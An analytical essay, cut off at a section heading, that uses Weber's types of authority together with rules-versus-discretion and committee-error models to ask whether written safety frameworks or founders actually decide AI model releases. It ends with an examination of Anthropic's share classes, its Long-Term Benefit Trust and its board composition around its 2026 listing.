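# Rules or a Founder's Discretion: Max Weber's Types of Authority and Who Decides Whether an AI Model Is Released

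## Weber's types of authority and how an AI model is released

Much of the work of the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) concerns why people obey those who rule them. He distinguished rulers whom people obey because a set of rules gives them an office from rulers whom people obey because of who they are. He was writing about private companies as well as states, churches and armies, so the distinction applies fairly easily to the release decision, in which an AI company that has finished a new model chooses whether to make it available, to whom, and with what safeguards. The companies that build the most capable models cite written policies, boards and committees as limits on their leaders, but at some of them a founder also holds a good deal of personal control. When the rules and the leader conflict, one has to give way, and Weber's terms help identify which.

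Weber classifies rulers most fully in *Economy and Society*, an unfinished treatise published in German in 1922. In its first part, published in English in 1947 as *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, he starts from the bare fact that people obey and builds up to the different kinds of ruler.

### Authority and legitimacy

Weber (1922) separates power from authority. Power is the probability that a person can carry out his will despite resistance, for whatever reason. Authority, a narrower concept, is the probability that a given group will obey a given command, and it requires that they be at least minimally willing to obey. A big bank that can dictate terms to smaller banks has power over them, but it gains authority only once it can issue orders that the smaller banks carry out because they are orders. An employer has authority over a worker even though the worker signed the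 contract freely and may resign.

People obey out of habit, affection, self-interest or idealism, and in the lecture *Politics as a Vocation* Weber also emphasises fear and the hope of reward. He thought that habit, affection, self-interest and idealism could not reliably hold an organisation together, even in combination. People must also believe that the ruler has a right to command, and Weber calls this belief legitimacy. It depends on what the followers think, whether or not the ruler deserves it. Not every subordinate has to be sincere, since some pretend out of self-interest and others see no alternative, but enough people must treat the ruler's claim as valid for it to secure the ruler's position.

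Anyone who rules more than a few people needs others to carry out orders. Weber calls these people the administrative staff. In an AI company, they are the researchers who train a model, the people who test it and the managers who run the launch. A ruler with a devoted staff, such as a loyal bodyguard, can rule even if no one else considers him legitimate, but the staff still need their own reason to obey. The ruler is stronger than any one member of the staff but weaker than all of them together, and they can make him powerless without conspiring. They are most loyal when both their standing and their income depend on him keeping his position.

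Weber sorts rulers by their claim to legitimacy. Legal-rational authority rests on enacted rules, traditional authority on custom, and charismatic authority on a person's exceptional gifts.

### Legal-rational authority

In this type, the rules are general and deliberately enacted, and administration consists in applying them to cases. Each office has a limited sphere of competence: certain duties, the powers needed for them, and stated conditions for using compulsion. No one has a duty to obey an order that falls outside that sphere. Offices form a hierarchy in which the higher supervises the lower and subordinates can appeal upward. The office is separate from the person who holds it. Officials do not own their posts or the equipment and funds they use, and they must account for the equipment and funds. They are appointed on the strength of their technical training and receive a salary.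 They record decisions in written files, even when they settle matters by talking first.

The remaining part of legal-rational authority is that whoever gives orders is also subject to the impersonal order. Weber applies this even to the elected president of a state. Subordinates owe obedience to the law, and to the president only within the law's limits. Without this part, the others are weak evidence of legal-rational authority, because an organisation can have job descriptions, a reporting line and complete archives while its head regards them as binding only on other people. Weber describes a similar mixture, "patrimonial bureaucracy", in which slaves or other dependants staff a hierarchy of well-defined, impersonal offices.

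In the essay *Bureaucracy*, Weber attributes the spread of bureaucracy to its technical superiority over other kinds of administration, which he compares to the superiority of machines over production without them. He lists precision, speed and continuity among its advantages. He also regarded the very large capitalist companies of his day as unequalled models of bureaucracy, so it is reasonable to look for bureaucracy inside a technology company.

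### Patrimonialism and sultanism

Under traditional authority, people obey out of personal loyalty to someone whose position custom has made sacred. Custom fixes the content of some commands. Beyond these, the chief may do as he pleases, granting or withholding favours according to his likes and dislikes. Subjects who resist accuse him of overstepping the customary limits, without challenging the system itself. Nobody can openly make new law, so innovators have to present a new rule as a forgotten old one.

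Weber classifies traditional rule by whether the ruler has a staff of his own. A council of elders or the patriarch of a household has none, so it depends on the group's goodwill and must rule on the group's behalf. Once a chief acquires his own staff, especially soldiers, he can begin to treat his authority as a possession that he may sell, pledge as security or divide among his heirs. Weber calls this patrimonialism. Its officials begin as household servants (the marshal once looked after the horses), and their tasks change as the ruler decides. When he intervenes in person, everyone else gives way. Weber cites a principle of Germanic law under which any court lost its jurisdiction while the chief was present.

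Sultanism is the extreme form of patrimonialism, in which the ruler's discretion outgrows the limits of custom. Weber insists that one shades into the other. In his view, a sultanist regime is never fully bound by tradition, even when it looks that way, and no impersonal rules replace the customs the ruler has escaped. Talcott Parsons (1947), in his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, describes the type as personal absolutism on a traditional basis. He adds that it seldom lasts long at full strength, because the administrative staff press the ruler until he accepts limits. The staff may have few gentler ways to do this than revolt. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *patrimonialism*, Weber thought such systems unstable because a palace revolt is the only way to voice dissent in them.

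A domineering founder, often compared to a sultan, may resemble one in having wide discretion and habitually treating the organisation as his own. But patrimonialism and sultanism are both forms of traditional authority. A sultan's subjects accept him because he holds a throne that their grandparents also obeyed. A ten-year-old company has no such tradition, and employees who follow its founder because they think he has more foresight than other people are responding to something closer to charisma.

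### Charisma, succession and routine

Weber defines charisma as a quality for which followers set a person apart and credit him with superhuman or at least exceptional powers. His examples include Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who he says may have been a sophisticated swindler, but only the followers' belief matters to the analysis. Followers regard recognizing the leader as their duty, and he does not regard their recognition as a vote. But he must keep proving his powers. If he fails for long, and especially if his leadership stops benefiting his followers, his authority is likely to disappear. This is why Chinese emperors did public penance for droughts and floods.

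A charismatic leader has disciples rather than the officials of a bureaucracy. He chooses them for their own gifts, they have no career or fixed salary, and he steps in whenever he judges one of them inadequate. He decides each matter afresh. Weber calls charismatic authority "foreign to all rules", unlike bureaucracy and unlike tradition, which at least binds rulers to precedent.

A purely charismatic leader recognises no position of power that rests on property, and in this respect the type fits company founders badly. A founder who keeps control because he holds a majority of the votes relies on company law, which is legal-rational, however much his employees admire him. He could keep his title even if they stopped believing in him entirely. But Weber thought that chiefs depend on their staffs, so the founder might then be unable to get a model built.

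Weber argues that pure charisma exists only at the beginning of a movement. Most disciples eventually want a family and a secure income, and the inner circle wants settled positions even more than ordinary followers do. Gifts and booty also cannot pay for permanent administration. Weber calls the resulting change the routinisation of charisma. Succession forces this change too, because the charisma belonged to one person, who dies or leaves.

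Weber lists six ways to choose a charismatic leader's successor. The followers may search for someone who shows the right signs, as Tibetan Buddhists do for a new Dalai Lama, or they may consult an oracle or draw lots. The leader may name an heir, or the staff may name one whom the community then recognises. The group may believe that charisma is inherited within the leader's family. Or it may believe that a ritual transmits charisma, in which case the charisma attaches to the office, and a priest's acts are valid whatever his personal character. All six shift belief from the original leader to a procedure, a bloodline or an office, and rules develop around each.

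Once a successor is found, the disciples must still become a staff that can do everyday work, which Weber considered the harder task. The claims of the old leader's personal followers often conflict with those of the new office-holders. The resulting authority may be traditional or legal. When disciples' missions become offices, Weber thought the result was much more often patrimonial than bureaucratic, and he found the bureaucratic form mainly in the ancient Mediterranean and the modern West. A start-up that hires managers and writes a handbook is going through some of this process, but by Weber's account it will not necessarily become a bureaucracy.

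All of these are ideal types, deliberately exaggerated models with which one can compare real cases. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), an article in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, warns that Weber meant his model of bureaucracy neither as a description nor as a recommendation. Weber himself says that organisations of one pure type are very rare. Obedience to law is partly habit, and so partly traditional. It also depends slightly on charisma, since a long run of failures can ruin any government. Napoleon was a charismatic ruler whose movement produced a strict bureaucracy. It is therefore more useful to ask which type of authority each of an AI company's decisions follows than to assign the whole company to one type.

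### Who stands above the bureaucracy, and who stands beside it

Weber expects the bureaucratic pattern not to fully apply at the top of an organisation. He observes that ministers and presidents need no technical qualification for their posts, which shows that they are officials only in a formal sense. He says the same of the managing director or president of a large business corporation. The capitalist entrepreneur's position, he writes, is "as definitely appropriated as is that of a monarch". He concludes that a bureaucratic organisation necessarily has at its head an element that is "at least not purely bureaucratic". Bureaucracy in his sense is a way of carrying out orders, and it does not determine who gives them or by what right.

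In the purest type of legal authority, even the supreme chief has only a sphere of legal competence, so rules can limit his power, though the officials under him do not. Officials also have power because of what they know. Weber thought a trained permanent official usually gets his way in the long run against a minister who is not a specialist. He made an exception for the entrepreneur, the only figure in modern society he considered at least relatively immune to control by bureaucratic knowledge. A founder who can interpret the test results himself is presumably even more immune.

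If the staff cannot be relied on to limit the chief, other bodies might. Weber discusses these under collegiality, his term for arrangements that prevent one person from holding sole authority. The most direct arrangement gives a second authority the right to delay or block the first's acts, as the tribunes could in Rome. Another makes an act valid only if several people agree to it, by majority or unanimously. A weaker arrangement requires the chief to hear advice but lets him ignore it.

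A body that can only advise may end up with great power or none. The Roman Senate formally only advised the magistrates, but it came to control finance, its members belonged to the same social class as the magistrates, and in time its recommendations had the force of commands. Frederick William I of Prussia had an advisory body of specialists, whose recommendations he could accept or reject. Weber thought this kind of council always helped consolidate the ruler's power. He noted that rulers often like their advisers to disagree, because they learn more that way and can play one side off against the other.

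Weber thought that committees deliberate more thoroughly than single heads, but that they are slow, require compromise and blur responsibility, almost completely when they are large. Where a committee holds executive power, its leading member tends to become more powerful than the rest, as the British prime minister did in the cabinet. Weber expected single heads to prevail over committees wherever speed matters, which gives reason to doubt that a committee will delay a product launch in a competitive market.

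In discussing the separation of powers, Weber considers a constitution that requires a king and a parliament to agree on a budget. He says that to learn who really rules, we have to ask what would happen if they failed to agree. England and Prussia had much the same formal requirement, but an English king of Weber's day who tried to govern without a budget would have risked his crown, while a Prussian king before the revolution of 1918 would not have.

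### The offices of a company

Companies have their own versions of these offices and bodies, and describing them requires four terms from company law. A board is the group of directors with the legal authority to oversee a company and to appoint or dismiss its chief executive. A charter is the founding legal document that sets out a company's purpose, its classes of shares and the powers attached to them, although some organisations also use the word for a published statement of principles. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Shares with extra votes carry more votes than ordinary shares, for example ten each instead of one.

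Shares with extra votes can give a founder control of a company while he owns only a small part of it. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns ten, with ten votes each, and other investors own 90 ordinary shares with one vote each. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53 per cent, with a tenth of the shares. If a simple majority elects the directors, he chooses the whole board that is supposed to supervise him. This is about as close as modern company law comes to the appropriated position that Weber compared to a monarch's.

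### How a model reaches the public

A release begins with training. Engineers run a very large body of text, images and computer code through thousands of specialised chips, usually for weeks or months, and the model learns to predict what comes next. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions, use tools such as a web browser, and refuse certain requests. The result is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

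Employees normally use a new model before anyone outside the company does, for work such as programming and research. Internal use has its own risks, since someone can steal the weights or the model can misbehave on the company's systems. A company may allow this use without ever deciding whether to release the model.

During and after training, staff test the model's capabilities, sometimes with outside specialists. They measure whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and how far it can carry out AI research by itself. They also look for deception and other unwanted behaviour. Many companies compare the results with thresholds, the capability levels at which specific safeguards are required. A company sets these thresholds in its safety framework, a published policy that also covers who decides. The safeguards include training the model to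 refuse harmful requests, screening requests and answers with separate programs, monitoring accounts, and tightening security around the model's weights. Testers then try to get past these safeguards.

A person or a body then looks at all this and decides whether to approve the release, postpone it, ask for more training, restrict the model to certain customers, or shelve it. A veto is the power to stop a release that others want, and an override is the power to release a model over others' objections. A company can give a committee the veto while its chief executive keeps the override in practice.

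A release may be full or staged. In a staged release, the company gives access first to a few selected organisations, then to paying developers and finally to the general public, watching for problems along the way. While the model runs on the company's computers, the company can withdraw it or tighten its safeguards. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and the company cannot withdraw them.

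Nearly all of this work is bureaucratic in Weber's sense, because specialists with defined tasks carry it out and record what they find. The release decision is the step most likely to be taken at the top of the organisation, which Weber thought could never be purely bureaucratic. Whoever decides will rarely have run the tests and will probably work from a summary. The people who chose the tests and wrote the summary therefore have some of the influence that Weber attributed to permanent officials.

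## How to tell a binding rule from a leader's discretion

When a company's safety framework permits a release that its chief executive also wants, an outsider cannot tell whether the framework affected the decision. Weber worked out who really ruled by asking what would happen if a king and a parliament disagreed. The same approach works for release decisions, once we define what it means for a rule to decide something.

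Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, starts from the fact that every rule generalises and so fits some cases badly. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. A person can treat such a rule as a rule of thumb and drop it whenever it fails to serve its purpose. Schauer counts people as deciding by rule only if they follow the rule even in those cases. In one of his examples, *United States v. Locke*, a badly drafted statute required people to file papers "before December 31". The plaintiffs filed on December 31, and the Supreme Court held them to the literal deadline.

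Suppose a framework requires thirty days of outside testing, and after ten days the chief executive is sincerely convinced that the model is safe. The requirement is binding if the company completes the other twenty days because the framework says so, but it is only a guideline if the company stops testing once the chief executive feels sure.

A rule can bind without being absolute. Schauer thinks American judges give most legal rules presumptive force, which means that they follow a rule unless they have a very strong reason against it. His evidence is that judges apply rules even in cases where the result is slightly wrong. A company's rule can therefore still bind if the company waives it once in an emergency, but not if it habitually waives it for any fairly good reason. Schauer also warns that when decision-makers reconsider their own role by deciding afresh each time how much weight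 a rule deserves, they usually end up giving themselves more power.

### Rules that give a founder discretion

Schauer separates rules that give someone the power to decide from rules that determine the decision. A police officer who may ticket all drivers exceeding 55 miles per hour, and no others, is subject to both kinds. She measures the speed but has no say over the limit. An officer whose only instruction is to "ensure safe driving" has much more freedom. Schauer's extreme case is the cadi, a judge who has the legal power to settle a dispute but is not restricted by any standard in settling it.

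A founder who is chief executive and holds most of the votes is in something like the cadi's position. Company law determines who elects the directors and who may sign contracts, but it gives little guidance on what test score should keep a model off the market. The founder can therefore lawfully decide by personal judgment, so showing that a release was lawful does not show that a rule determined it. He seldom needs to break a rule, because he can replace the directors or have them rewrite the framework.

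The rules that empower the founder also bind him to some extent. If his share of the votes falls to 49 per cent, he may lose control of the board. But those rules only limit who decides, and the new majority may have just as much discretion.

### Six questions about a release rule

An outsider can put the following questions to any rule that a company cites as a limit on its leader.

1. Did the company fix the criterion before it knew the results? Staff who write a threshold after seeing the test scores can place it just above them. A company can also fix a criterion early that settles very little. "Safeguards must be adequate" resembles the instruction to ensure safe driving, and it leaves the decision to whoever interprets "adequate".

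2. Who judges whether the model meets the criterion? Even a precise threshold needs someone to establish the facts. A chief executive who decides which tests were valid can obey a strict rule to the letter and still choose the outcome.

3. Who can waive the criterion for a single release? A waiver leaves the rule standing for next time, so it attracts less attention than a change of policy. It matters a good deal whether the person who wants the release is also the person who grants the waiver.

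4. Who can amend the criterion, and how fast? If a leader can rewrite the framework on the afternoon before a launch, the power to amend is as good as a waiver. The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, suggested that Congress could legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years. Few AI companies could live with two years, but a delay only has to outlast the pressure for a particular launch.

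5. Who can enforce the criterion against the leader? This person needs the power to stop the release, and preferably a livelihood that does not depend on the leader.

6. Does anyone record the reasons, and who can read them? Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules because everyone can then see when a policymaker departs from them. Records from the time are also the best evidence of what the leader wanted before the decision, which people tend to remember differently afterwards.

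A leader who controls how a rule is interpreted, waived or amended can often get round it without breaking it, so a good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. The answers on paper may also differ from those in practice. In *Federalism and Central Bank Independence* (1998), Lohmann distinguishes the German central bank's formal independence from its independence in behaviour, which rose and fell with party control of the institutions that could block changes.

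### Why only test cases are informative

Even if a company truthfully reports that it followed its framework at every release, that record may mean little. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain why with the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about the same small number of mistakes, and she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces.

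Downs and his co-authors propose measuring a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that the treaties require little. A company that writes its own safety framework has at least as much choice as a government, and it can set thresholds that its models will not reach for years. Complying with such a framework would be easy, even over ten releases.

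A rule that requires more also needs stronger enforcement. In Downs and colleagues' model of two countries that promise each other lower tariffs, a 5 per cent cut holds if each threatens to abandon the treaty for two periods after a violation. Even a threat to abandon it for ever cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. A framework that has worked well without enforcement while it required little may therefore fail once it starts to delay valuable launches.

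The scholars whom Downs and his co-authors criticise, among them Abram and Antonia Chayes, argue that most breaches are not deliberate but result from ambiguous wording, limited capacity and events outside a government's control. A test report missing from a company's record may likewise mean only that a team was overstretched. Breaches deserve suspicion when they repeatedly favour what the leader wanted.

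A test case is a decision in which the rule conflicted with what the leader wanted. A rule may permit or forbid a release, and a leader may want to release the model or hold it back, which gives four combinations.

| The rule | The leader wants to | What the outcome can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| permits release | release | Whether the company followed its procedure | Whether the rule could have stopped the leader |
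| forbids release | hold | Whether staff applied the criterion as written | Whether the leader would have held the model without the rule |
| forbids release | release | Whether the rule restrains the leader | Without further evidence, why the company held the model, if it did |
| permits release | hold | Whether anyone can release over the leader's objection | Whether the rule restrains a leader who wants to release |

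The most informative case is one in which the rule forbids a release that the leader wants. If the company releases the model anyway, the rule did not bind on that occasion, though it may still have presumptive force if the reason was extraordinary. Reinterpreting the results, granting a waiver or amending the framework to allow the release is also evidence that the rule does not bind, if the leader could do it alone. If the company withholds the model, an observer still has to rule out other explanations, such as a shortage of chips or a customer's complaint. The strongest evidence that the rule binds is a leader who objected at the time but complied. Schauer similarly cites judges who plainly disliked the result of a rule but applied it anyway.

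When a rule permits a release but the leader prefers to hold the model back, there is usually no conflict, because the rule doesn't require a release. The leader may just be more cautious than the framework. The case becomes a test of the leader's discretion if the framework requires the company to release any model that passes, or if the board or investors try to force a launch.

Test cases will be rare, partly because a good rule prevents them. A leader who knows that a model will fail may cancel it months before anyone would have proposed a release, which leaves little evidence of the rule's effect. Downs and his co-authors suggest estimating what a state would have done without the treaty from its earlier behaviour or from the trend at the time. Similarly, one could compare how long an AI company tested its models before and after it adopted the framework. That is cruder evidence than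 a test case, since testing may have lengthened for other reasons.

### Vetoes and overrides

A committee with a veto can block a release that the leader wants, but it cannot force one that the leader opposes. If the chief executive can override the veto, the committee is in effect an adviser, whatever its title. It may still make a release embarrassing if its objection becomes public.

The effect of the two powers also depends on what happens if nobody acts. Before launch, the model stays unreleased by default, and a veto can keep it that way. After launch, the model stays available unless someone has the power to order its withdrawal, which a committee that could only refuse permission does not have. A staged release raises the same problem at each stage, because a committee that approved access for fifty companies may or may not have a say when the company opens the model to everyone.

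### Why a leader might want to be bound

Kydland and Prescott showed why even a well-meaning and well-informed policymaker might want limits on their own discretion, without being pressured to accept them. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. If people build there anyway, its best response is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government has to pay for the protection. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this. The same problem arises with patents. Once an invention exists, it would be efficient to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected this would have less reason to invent.

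The plan that was best at the start stops being the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott set it out with two periods, in which the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂ and people make decisions x₁ and x₂. Society's welfare S depends on all four. A government that waits until the second period treats x₁ as settled and chooses π₂ so that

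(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

But people chose x₁ partly by guessing π₂. The best plan takes this into account, and its condition has an additional term on the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The first factor measures how the expected later policy affects people's earlier decisions, and the bracketed term measures how those decisions affect welfare. Choosing the policy again in the second period gives the best result only if one of the two is zero.

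None of this requires a bad ruler. Stokey (2003) remarks in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that complaints are easy to understand when the ruler is a greedy despot or citizens want different things. Kydland and Prescott's result was surprising, Stokey adds, because it held even when households were identical.

In an invented example, good researchers will join an AI company only if they expect it to hold back any model that fails its safety tests. Their work is worth 10 to the company, and releasing a failed model is worth another 6. Once the researchers have joined, the company gets 16 by releasing and 10 by holding back, so it releases. Researchers who foresee this stay away, and the company gets only 6. If a rule that the leader cannot undo required the company to hold back failed models, the researchers would join and the company would get 10. The same reasoning applies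 to a rival that will delay its own model only if it expects the company to do the same.

The argument works only if outsiders act on their expectations before the leader decides, and only if they can see that the rule binds. A leader who can get the 10 with a rule that only looks binding will prefer that. Concern for reputation may also partly restrain the leader, as a rule would, because researchers can resign after the first broken promise. It restrains the leader less when one release is valuable enough to be worth their resignations.

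### Rules with an escape clause

A fixed rule can be badly wrong in a situation nobody foresaw. A framework might forbid releasing a model with strong hacking skills just when defenders urgently need it to repair software that criminals are attacking. In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann analysed a compromise for central banks, in which the government can set the rule aside but incurs a penalty for doing so.

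In Lohmann's model, a policymaker appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the policymaker does, and can dismiss the banker but loses something by doing so. In ordinary times the policymaker would lose more than it gained from dismissal, so the banker's policy stands. After an extreme shock the gain would outweigh the loss, and the banker, knowing this, gives way. A safety committee could behave the same way by approving releases that it expects the leader to force through, so a record without a single override does not prove that the committee had its way.

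Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998), in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*, note that work following Lohmann defines a bank's independence as the loss incurred by overriding it. They instead model independence as the weight γ, between 0 and 1, given to the bank's aims in setting policy, while ε measures how much more the bank cares about inflation than society does. Only the product γε matters for policy, so a bank with half the weight (γ = 0.5) and ε = 2 produces the same policy as a fully independent bank with ε = 1. By analogy, appointing very cautious people to a safety committee can make up for some lack of power, but their caution makes no difference if the committee has no weight. The model also implies that the best value of γε is lower when shocks are larger, which supports leaving AI companies some flexibility, since surprises are common in their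 field.

A rule should be hard enough to waive that ordinary commercial impatience doesn't justify it, but not so hard that a leader can't waive it in an emergency. Suppose a chief executive can waive a test only by publishing a signed explanation and then waiting sixty days. Nobody would use this waiver to launch three weeks early. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, give the penalty for going back on a commitment as a key reason why policymakers avoid strong ones. If a company's leader can waive a rule without any penalty, the leader has not committed to much.

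### How much a second approver adds

Companies often point to the number of people who must approve a release. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analyse how such requirements combine the errors of individuals. In their basic model each member judges a project and reports only approval or disapproval. If each of n members approves with probability p, and the project needs at least k approvals, it passes with probability

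Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summing from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. When there are two members and both must approve, this reduces to p².

Suppose, for illustration, that a single decider wrongly passes 20 per cent of unsafe models and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of safe ones. The company then adds an equally skilled approver who judges independently, and it releases a model only if both approve. The share of unsafe models released falls from 20 per cent to 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). The share of safe models blocked nearly doubles, from 10 per cent to 19 per cent, because a safe model gets both approvals with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

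If one model in ten is unsafe, the additional approver stops the release of unsafe models amounting to 0.1 × 0.16 = 1.6 per cent of all models, but also blocks safe models amounting to another 0.9 × 0.09 = 8.1 per cent. Leaving aside the resources the review uses, the additional approver is worthwhile if an unsafe release does more than about five times as much harm as a safe release does good.

Now suppose that the added approver copies the original decider 80 per cent of the time and judges independently otherwise. When the added approver copies, the pair make the same errors as one person. Overall, the pair pass 16.8 per cent of unsafe models (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 4) and block 11.8 per cent of safe ones (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 19). The company still formally requires two approvals, but the added approver reduces the share of unsafe models that pass by only a fifth as much as a fully independent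 one would.

| Arrangement | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that the company blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One decider | 20% | 10% |
| Two independent approvers, both must agree | 4% | 19% |
| Two approvers, one copying 80% of the time | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| Two independent people, either can release | 36% | 1% |
| Three independent approvers, two must agree | 10.4% | 2.8% |

If either of two people can release a model alone, an unsafe model is blocked only when both reject it. If each rejects 80 per cent of unsafe models, 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36 per cent are released. Adding a person with the power to release has the opposite effect from adding one with a veto. A majority of three releases fewer unsafe models and blocks fewer safe ones than a single decider, but it requires three reviews. Sah and Stiglitz stress that the cost of such reviews is why no organisation decides perfectly. They add that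 approvals given one after another cause delays, which can reduce a project's value if competitors act first.

Even approvers who are willing to object can fail to be independent. If both read the same summary of the same tests, they will tend to miss the same danger, and adding signatures will not reveal what the tests did not measure. An approver is more likely to defer when the original decider appointed them, sets their pay or announces an opinion first. A company that wants the 4 per cent rather than the 16.8 per cent would do better to give its approvers separate evidence and job security than to add a third signature from the same management team.

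## Charters, trusts and founders' votes

Founders who want to bind themselves and their company for the long term usually start with its founding documents, because these are harder to change than a policy. Their lawyers first write in a purpose other than profit, so that directors may lawfully give up some profit for it. They then let someone who cares about that purpose, and who preferably gains nothing from the share price, appoint directors. Finally, they make both provisions hard to amend.

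Each step depends on the next. A written purpose achieves little if investors who want higher returns choose the directors, and a separate body that appoints directors is weak if those investors can abolish it. Even when all the steps work, they mostly produce rules like those Schauer's cadi had, which settle who decides whether to release a model but leave the decision open.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both tried to bind themselves in this way.

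### What a written purpose requires

Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's directors must weigh this purpose, stockholders' interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

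This duty gives directors wide discretion. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the arrangement as giving the company's board "legal latitude". If shareholders sued directors for delaying a profitable model on safety grounds, the directors would have a good defence, but they would have almost as good a defence if they had released it. Delaware's statute protects an informed and disinterested balancing decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, so someone who fears harm from a model but owns no shares cannot use this provision. In a listed company, the stockholders suing must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

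A company can also reword its purpose. Willison (2026) compared Anthropic's successive certificates of incorporation, the legal charters it files with the state. In 2021 the stated goal was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions have the present wording. It is hard to think of a model whose release one version would block and the other would allow.

### Two sets of voters at Anthropic

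Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Before the listing, the company asked its shareholders to approve special voting shares for its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The resulting structure has five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but together never more than 49.9% of the general vote |
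| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote |

Only Classes A and N carry a financial stake. The general vote covers most stockholder decisions, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. The founders will win any such vote if they act together, even against every other stockholder.

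The seven founders own a much smaller share of the company than of its votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares and that 847 million shares amount to about 5 per cent of the company. On those figures, the founders together own roughly a tenth. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, which would leave them with about 2 per cent in total and the same majority of the votes. Issuing new stock does not dilute that majority either.

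Seven founders own the Class F share: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of them can direct its vote, so the Amodeis need the support of two others. If no majority forms, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. Weber would have called this collegiality, and it makes Anthropic a poor example of rule by a single founder.

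Anthropic nonetheless justifies the arrangement by the personal qualities of the seven, describing them in the prospectus as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Weber thought charismatic leaders justify themselves in this way, by claiming special gifts, but here company law secures the power whether or not anyone believes the claim.

### The board the Trust elects

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic's management, elects four of the company's seven directors. The founders' share normally determines who fills the other three seats. If every seat is full and the Trust's four directors agree, they can outvote the other three.

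The Trust has had trouble keeping its majority on the board. According to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the Trust's appointees had become a majority, but one of them, Jay Kreps, left in May, leaving them as three of the six directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, found the seat still empty on 7 October. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive could break ties on the board if he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

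Suppose the Trust's three directors had wanted to stop a release at that point, while the two Amodeis and the investors' representative wanted to go ahead. The vote would have been tied three to three, and Dario Amodei would have used his casting vote to release the model. If a fourth Trust director had agreed with the other three, the vote would have been four to three against release. The Trust could have filled the seat itself. It may have been looking for the right person, but for at least four months it lacked the majority on which the usual description of its power depends.

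### How trustees are chosen

The trustees elect their own successors and serve one-year terms. When the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined them in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) stressed that trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. Four of the five seats were filled in late October. The other trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

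Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks this looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". His complaint has some force, because none of the four made a career in building or testing AI models, so they would depend heavily on the company's own staff for technical questions. A trustee who meets those specialists only occasionally is in an even weaker position than Weber's untrained minister. But a trustee does not have to interpret every test result to recognise when a chief executive is evading questions about them.

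The founders may also have some influence over candidates for the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the Trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the Nasdaq exchange's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, so the Trust's independence was part of the legal basis for giving a founder a role in nominations. How much this matters depends on whether the committee can do anything about the Trust's preferred candidates.

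### Who can end or overrule the Trust

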